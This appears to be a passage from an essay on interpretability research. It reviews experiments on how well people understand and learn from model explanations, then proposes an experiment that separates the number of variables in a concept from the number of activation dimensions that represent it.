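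In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues showed people a model that estimates apartment prices in New York. The model adds up a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom. Some participants saw a version with two features and others saw one with eight. Within each group, some saw the amounts and others saw only the estimates. Everyone saw the same facts about the same apartments, and both versions gave the same rounded estimates for the ten typical apartments used in the main comparison. Any difference in performance therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

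In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people predicted the model's estimates best when they saw the amounts for two features. Those who saw the amounts for eight features did worse than everyone else, including those who saw no amounts. A second experiment with 750 new participants gave the same result.

The effects are additive in both versions, so the participants who saw eight amounts had more to read and more steps, but no single step was more complex. People can fail just because a task is long, so a low score doesn't prove that a concept relates too many variables.

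People can also predict a model's output without knowing when it is wrong. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's estimate was far too high. People who could see the amounts corrected this mistake less than people who could not. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

Lage and colleagues compared several ways of making an explanation more complex. Their participants read made-up rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so prior knowledge could not help. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments, and between 52 and 70 people in each experiment passed the practice questions.

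Adding new concepts, each defined as a combination of inputs, slowed people down the most, by about 20 seconds overall. Longer explanations added about 10 seconds, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same inputs in more lines made little difference. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because people took more time to avoid mistakes.

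People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when a new concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled it out each time. This is consistent with the idea that chunks make reasoning easier, because a chunk helps once a person knows it well, and the names were new to these participants, who had to look up what they meant. Someone who renames part of a network's concept to make it simpler should therefore let people practise with the new name before testing them.

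Every question in these experiments used three facts about the alien. More concepts meant more definitions to work through, so the extra time again reflects additional steps rather than more inputs to relate.

### Recent work on learning from models

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested people who worked with a model and could see the concepts behind its answers. Experts who could also adjust the concepts were right 75% of the time, and 81.7% if they saw which parts of the image influenced the model's answer. The study had too few experts to establish that the difference was real. Among lay people, the largest gain came from having a more accurate model, and adjusting the concepts sometimes led them to trust the model too much. The participants had the model's help throughout, so their scores don't measure what they could have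 done alone. Schut and colleagues tested their grandmasters without AlphaZero's help, which is a better test of learning.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. The deeper layers may hold concepts that people lack, but testing whether people could learn them would take a teaching experiment.

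*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models teach people such concepts in conversation. The model would keep track of what a learner knows and choose explanations and puzzles to match. This could be a good way to teach, but it would complicate a test of capacity, which needs a fixed lesson. Each person would get a different lesson, and the model might break a concept into easier steps for some people and not for others. Kim and colleagues themselves warn that such conversations are hard to reproduce and to compare under controlled conditions.

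### A test that separates the two counts

To find out which count matters, an experiment has to vary the number of variables and the number of dimensions separately while keeping the amount of material the same. Researchers could do this with networks trained on rules they wrote themselves, because they would know how many variables each rule relates.

Suppose the networks rate how likely a machine is to fail, based on sensors that read either high or low. The experiment would have two sets of rules:

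- **Four variables:** There are four types of machine with three sensors each, and the effect of each sensor depends on the other two. Each rule relates three sensors and the rating.
- **Six variables:** There is one type of machine with five sensors, and the effect of each sensor depends on the other four. The rule relates five sensors and the rating.

Both sets have 32 combinations of readings (4 × 8 and 2⁵). Du and Sun matched their cake problems in a similar way. The sets skip five variables, where the evidence is unclear, and go straight to six, where the academics in the 2005 experiment failed. The effect sizes should be irregular so that people cannot use a shortcut such as counting the high sensors.

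The researchers would then train two kinds of network on each set of rules, with layers of the same width. In one kind, they would restrict the rank of a layer's activations to five. In the other, they would leave the rank unrestricted and keep only networks that use at least 20 directions for the rules. (The maximum for 32 combinations is 31.)

Two networks that have learned the same rule give the same ratings, so if participants saw only the ratings, the number of dimensions could hardly affect what they learn. The lesson should therefore depend on the activations, as it did in the chess study. The machines could also differ in irrelevant details, such as age and size, and the researchers would use each network's concept directions to choose which machine illustrates each combination. All 32 examples would stay on the screen so that nobody has to memorise them.

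The questions should ask how the effects depend on one another. For example, a question about three sensors could be, "High heat raises the risk more when vibration is high. Does high pressure make this difference larger or smaller?" Asking for a rating would not be enough, because people could look it up among the examples. Each problem would cover all 32 combinations and have the same number of possible answers, so guessing would be equally likely to succeed in every condition.

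The two accounts predict different scores:

| Variables | Directions | If dimensions set the limit | If variables set the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Up to 5 | High | High |
| Four | 20 or more | Low | High |
| Six | Up to 5 | High | Near chance |
| Six | 20 or more | Low | Near chance |

The two middle rows distinguish between the accounts. A control group would answer the same questions after studying examples of unrelated rules, to show how much of any success comes from general practice.

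The experiment would need far more than four people. It would need about 58 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 50% in the share of people who solve a problem. Showing that dimensions make little or no difference would require about 144 people per condition, for a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

If people fail on six variables, the researchers could repeat the test with a new group who have first learned a step-by-step procedure or practised with a name for some combination of sensors. If the new group succeeds, the concept is too complex to grasp in one step, but people can learn it in parts.
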